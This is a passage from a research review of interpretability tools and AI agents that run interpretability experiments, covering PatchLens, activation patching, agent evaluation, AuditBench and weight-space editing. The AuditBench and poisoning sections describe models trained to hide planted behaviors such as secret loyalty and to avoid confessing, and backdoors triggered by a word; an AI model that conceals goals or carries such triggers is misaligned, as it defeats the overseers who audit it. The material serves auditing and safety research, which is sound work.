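PatchLens, from November 2026, also uses NDIF and is meant for people with no technical background. It shows a grid with one row per prompt token and one column per layer, and each cell shows the logit lens's top token. The user can click a cell to see more tokens, or drag it onto a second prompt's grid to patch the state. A third grid shows the patched run and marks which cells changed. Lincroft and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned and Jacobian lenses because those need to be fitted separately for each model. The readings are therefore less accurate, but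 users have a much wider choice of models.

| Interface | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Interpretability Tool (2020) | Predictions, attention patterns, influential words | The text | Whether an edit changes the prediction, and accuracy on groups of examples |
| LM-Debugger (2022) | Predictions at each layer, the most active neurons | The activity of chosen neurons | Whether the generated text changes |
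| Transformer Debugger (2024) | Components that favor one token over another | Whether a component is active | Whether the preference between the tokens changes |
| LM Transparency Tool (2024) | Paths, heads and neurons with large contributions | The text and the threshold | How contributions differ between prompts |
| Neuronpedia | Features, attribution graphs, lens readings | The strength of features | Whether steering changes the text |
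| NDIF Workbench (2025) | Readings from large open models | The prompt and the model | How readings differ between prompts |
| PatchLens (2026) | Logit lens readings at every layer and token | One state, copied from another prompt | Whether the prediction changes |

### What non-experts did with PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues began with the workshop mentioned earlier, where thirteen philosophy graduate students used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting in their own prompts. One student's prompt paired "man" with "woman", "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress", and ended with "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student did not know how to draw a general conclusion about the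 model from this.

Several participants also wanted to intervene. One called the logit lens "only a partial view". When the researchers asked what a better tool should offer, some described a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows. Without prompting, they had identified the main reason to use activation patching, and Lincroft and colleagues added the technique to the design.

The researchers tested the finished interface in a study of 61 people with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how a transformer works by showing the parts of a small GPT-2. Afterwards, everyone answered the same 13 questions about how language models produce text.

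| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

The difference in scores was −1.22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34. PatchLens users may have learned considerably less or about the same, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions. One question used the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never taught, and excluding that question reduced the gap to 0.91 out of 12. Participants took no test beforehand, and the Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in learning about AI, so some of the gap may have existed from the beginning.

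The difference in prompts is much clearer, but the interface may not be the main cause. The PatchLens tutorial included 18 examples and suggested that people try their own prompts. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered, and nine people never ran anything else. Many PatchLens users kept the form of an example and changed the content. Twelve tried factual completions modeled on the landmark prompts, such as one about the capital of Australia. Testing a version of Transformer Explainer with similar suggestions would show how much of the difference came from the tutorial.

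People's ratings of the two tools differed clearly only on mental demand. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Nearly half of Transformer Explainer users mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with only a tenth of PatchLens users. One PatchLens user spent a long time dragging cells and still wasn't sure whether the patch had worked.

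PatchLens users also rated their understanding higher than their answers justified on six of the nine topics, compared with one for Transformer Explainer users. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, but it suggests a possible risk that users mistake seeing an answer change after a patch for understanding why it changed. The questions covered only what either tool could teach, so the study doesn't show whether PatchLens users could plan a patching experiment or interpret one correctly.

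### Sweeps and verification

PatchLens limits each patch to one layer, one position and one pair of prompts. Lincroft and colleagues considered patches at several locations but decided that these would make the idea harder to follow. This is sensible for teaching, but it means that researchers can use the interface to form a hypothesis and gather very little of the evidence for it. Repeating the 800-patch sweep described earlier on 50 pairs would take 40,000 drags, while with a library it takes a loop of a few lines.

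Working by hand also makes it easy to cherry-pick results by accident. Someone who tries thirty cells and finds one that changes the answer to "Paris" will remember that one. The other twenty-nine matter just as much because they show whether the effect is specific to one place. A saved sweep keeps all thirty results, so other people can see how unusual the successful one was.

The user also has to plan the verification by choosing fair test prompts, deciding what result should count against an explanation, and thinking of controls for the software to run. Among the interfaces in the table, the Language Interpretability Tool is the oldest and does the most to encourage testing on a whole dataset. Most later interfaces gave users more access to the model's internals but went back to examining one prompt at a time.

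An interface and a library work well together. A researcher can look for a promising layer and position in PatchLens, write down what should happen on new prompts, and then test all of those prompts with NNsight on the same NDIF model. For circuits, *CircuitKIT* covers more of this process by combining the search with several tests of the result and with uses such as pruning or editing the model. It also helps turn tables of data into the matched prompts that many searches need, which researchers otherwise write by hand.

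Experiments are easier to share than they used to be, because both pyvene's settings and NNsight's graphs can be saved in a file that another researcher can run. The file records exactly which activation changed and how, but not how many other interventions the first researcher tried. A second researcher can therefore reproduce the result perfectly and still learn little about whether it is typical.

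### Why these tools need the weights

A hook has to run inside the program that computes the activations. For a closed model, that program runs on the company's servers, so no library can attach a hook without the company's permission. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of NDIF, which can run open models but not GPT-4 or Claude.

The obstacle is not purely technical. They argue that a company could accept intervention graphs and keep the weights on its own servers, and they encourage companies to do so. But a service that returned every activation would give away a great deal. Many of a model's operations multiply a vector by a matrix of weights, $y = Wx$. If $x$ has $d$ entries, then $d$ independent examples of $x$ and $y$ are enough to calculate the whole matrix:

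$$W = YX^{-1}$$

(The columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the examples.) For a stream with 16,384 dimensions, that is 16,384 tokens of text, which a user could collect from a few long documents. A company would therefore have to limit what users can save, perhaps to summary results such as logit differences. Users could still run many patching experiments, but they couldn't train a new lens or a sparse autoencoder on the activations.

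No such service exists for Claude, so outside researchers can only look for Anthropic's findings in open models. If a finding doesn't appear there, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the models work differently.

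## AI agents that run interpretability experiments

Libraries and interfaces can run an experiment, but a person usually has to choose the prompts, interpret the result and decide what to try next. Researchers have begun to give these jobs to AI agents, language models that work in a loop and can call software tools. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay and colleagues built such an agent mainly to find out how these agents should be evaluated.

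### One cycle of the agent

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It doesn't search for circuits. The researchers give it 20 prompts from a task and one component of a circuit that earlier work has already identified, and the agent has to describe what that component does. It starts with attention patterns and logit lens readings for ten of the prompts, then repeats four steps:

1. Interpret the results so far.
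2. Write three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. Choose the next experiments and give a reason for each. The agent can write new prompts and request a logit lens reading, an attention pattern or activation patching between two prompts.
4. Receive the output from a separate program that runs the experiments.

To test whether a head in the indirect object circuit responds only to acts of giving, the agent wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", which keeps the structure but has no gift. If the head still attended to "Michael", a description that mentions giving would be too narrow. In another prompt, the agent replaced the people with a company and a client.

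The cycle ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. Claude then groups components that have similar descriptions. A judge model, GPT-5, matches each of the agent's descriptions to one in the original paper. The agent gets credit if the judge picks the description that the human researchers gave the same component.

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuit analyses. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 cycles per component. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, though seldom for a whole circuit. But Claude did about as well in a much simpler system, where it received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its description in one pass. By this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent benefit.

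### Problems with using published work as the answer key

The published description may be incomplete, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M described earlier, and an agent can then lose credit for an accurate report. An analysis of LLaMA-7B on prompts about objects in boxes had assigned one role to a large group of heads, but both systems found that several of them didn't consistently behave that way.

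The score also doesn't reflect how the agent reached its answer. The agent often tested its hypotheses on new kinds of prompts, which the one-pass system couldn't do, but a lucky guess scores the same as a tested answer.

The most serious problem is that the agent may have memorized the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. An agent studying head 9.9 could therefore run a dozen experiments, ignore the results and repeat the 2022 paper's description. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

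This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and made mistakes in its answers even though it could list the correct ones when asked. For the boxes task, Claude didn't seem to remember the paper but could still guess an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed each real result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

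$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy hardly changed until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially for both systems. The fall shows that Claude wasn't just reciting the paper. The lack of change before that is harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may still have seen the pattern through the noise. A useful further test would give the heads false numbers, so that anything Claude remembered would point to the wrong role.

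### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the query and key weights (KQ) and, separately, the value and output weights (OV). They measured how much each swap changed the next-token distribution, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

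$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

A grouping is good if heads are close to the other members of their group and far from everything else. The silhouette score expresses this for one head, where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows average scores.

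| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping but usually did worse than the human researchers. Results varied a lot between runs, and the agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published one. The measure could therefore help researchers choose among runs. In GPT-2 small, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more with the published groups on the indirect object task (rank correlation of 0.74), but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship (0.03).

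However, this measure tests only the grouping. If the agent grouped the three name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors, its score would not change. A grouping that Claude remembered from the paper would also score well. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved.

### Automatic labels for attribution graphs

Sorting features into supernodes is the slow manual step in making an attribution graph readable. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* automates this step by giving a language model the feature descriptions and asking it to group the features. For 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example. Its groups scored as well on automated measures of interpretability as groups made by people.

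A language model that groups features after reading a question about Dallas can infer from the question alone that some of them should represent Texas. Finding a group of Texas features also doesn't show that the answer depended on them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by fixed rules, based on how they respond to related prompts. To test whether a group affects the answer, it swaps the group's features and compares the effect with that of swapping random features. The random set has the same number of features in each layer, so a larger effect from the group can't be explained just by how many features were swapped or in which layers. Researchers could apply the same control to groups made by a language model.

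### AuditBench and planted behaviors

Researchers can test an agent on a model in which they have planted a new behavior, so that the agent can't recall the answer from published work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behavior when asked. An investigator agent autonomously examines them with a set of tools, which the researchers can change to see which ones help.

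The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. How the researchers planted the behavior also made a big difference to an agent's success rate. Models that learned their behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made auditing harder. As with the planted objective described earlier, an agent can find the behavior without explaining the computation behind it.

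### A repair that works

Agents can also change a model. A successful change doesn't guarantee that the agent's explanation is right, so the explanation needs its own test. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes eight experiments by an MIT team in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, edited or wrote the weights of other networks. Other researchers quickly checked the work, which makes it a good case for judging the change and the explanation separately.

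The best-known experiment involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. Astra could analyze the model's weights in Python and run it on practice problems up to 50 times, but couldn't train it. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, in the MLPs of layers 15 and 19.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
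| GSM8K (math word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, and the MIT team both point out that the edit removes an obstacle but doesn't add mathematical ability. The team's control experiment supports this. Gemma 3 270M is weak at math but rarely loops, and Astra's edits raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

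In *A Bias in Disguise* (2026), Hussamuddin Syed (not the Syed who worked on attribution patching) tested the public edited model and confirmed that the change itself works. The model gave finished, correct answers to 52.1% of MATH-500 problems. Syed also found that the unedited model scores 41.0% with its long reasoning mode switched off, so much of the gain may come from restoring an ability the model already had.

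It's less clear how reliably Astra can find such a repair. The MIT team ran it only once for each limit on the number of practice runs. With a limit of 25, the edited model reached just 14.1% on MATH-500.

### Why the repair works

Astra traced the loops to one direction $u$ that the two MLPs write to the residual stream. Maier describes the edit as subtracting that direction, but Syed compared the weights and found something different. On the edited columns of each matrix $W$, the new weights are approximately

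$$W' = W - 6\,uu^\top W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u^\top W' = -5\,u^\top W$$

for a direction of length 1. Replacing the 6 with a 1 would have removed the direction. Astra's edit reverses it and makes it five times as large. The edited neurons normally write about 40% to 56% more along this direction when the model is looping than when it finishes, so the direction probably has something to do with loops. But that is a correlation. A better test would be to remove the direction exactly, and to add it during an answer that would otherwise finish and see whether the model starts looping.

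Quite different edits also stop the loops. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task, and Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude's edits all acted at the output. They scaled the final normalization, which raises the effective temperature, and changed the logits of "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker. Scaling alone raised the score to only about 21% to 22%. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two reruns of the math edit changed a matrix in layer 23.

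Syed also tried ordinary training on a small number of weights, using the model's own correct answers. This table shows MATH-500 scores with a 4,096-token limit. The unedited model scores 15.4% under that limit.

| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

In the larger edits, which are about the size of Astra's, random positions work almost as well as chosen ones. A successful edit of this size is therefore weak evidence about where the fault lies, much as Hase and colleagues found for edits to facts. The result doesn't show that Astra's choice was arbitrary, because training finds good values for whatever weights it can change.

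The edits may also help in different ways. Under the MIT team's settings, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's larger one scored 45.6%, but Astra's edit combined with Syed's at half strength scored 62.2%. With both edits, the model used about half as many tokens as with Astra's alone. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves the reasoning and the larger edit makes the model stop once it is done, but hasn't tested this directly.

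Astra could also try edits on practice problems, so *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding.

### Independent tests of what Astra read

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days replicating parts of the MIT work other than the Qwen repair. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, includes the clearest case of an explanation passing an independent test.

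The researchers first had Astra write the weights of a network that plays the game Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. Three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original. Astra also wrote networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game, which averaged 515. Its network for the standard game scored almost nothing on those versions, so Astra wasn't just recalling a network from its training data.

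The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra, separately, to translate Astra's standard Breakout network into a Python program without running the network. Each model's program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also described the design that Astra had given when it wrote the network, in which some units predict where the ball will land and others move the paddle there.

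That is a strong result for an unusually easy network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and Astra built it from an explicit plan. Ordinary training uses nearly all the weights and follows no such plan. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, a task with no simple program, Astra's attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 96.7%.

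In all 12 attempts, Astra also correctly named the game that a trained network plays. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But Goedecke (2026) showed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of Python can turn the first layer into a picture of the board, from which a person could probably guess most of the games.

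Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own choosing. Astra recovered the layout of the board every time but mostly missed how the games work. For example, it identified Whac-A-Mole but incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it.

An agent can also answer from prior expectations instead of reading the model. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, trained on one each of English, Japanese in Roman letters and Python code. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. The attention heads it identified always included the one that copies earlier text, so it could read some of the structure.

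The Turing Institute's last experiments are the closest to a safety audit. The researchers gave Astra the weights of two small language models as text, with no way to run code, and asked which one they had poisoned. The poisoned model produces gibberish whenever its input contains a certain trigger word.

| What Astra had to identify | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
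| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| The malicious one of two adapters (small sets of added weights) | 23 of 32 |

Random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak. More importantly, Astra never found the trigger word or correctly described the harmful behavior. In the ten runs where it always picked the right model, it pointed to rare tokens that the poisoned model had evidently trained on and took them for the trigger, though they probably came from the gibberish. For the model poisoned afterwards, it mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early. An auditor who checked only whether Astra picked the right model would have missed these errors.

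Goworek and colleagues call weight reading "a promising but early tool for interpretability". This seems fair, although their evidence is also preliminary. Most of their results come from one to five runs, and Claude and Astra wrote most of the experiment code, which nobody has independently reviewed. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits how many weights a model may edit, similarly reports that language models still lack the precision to fix a specific fault without damaging something else.
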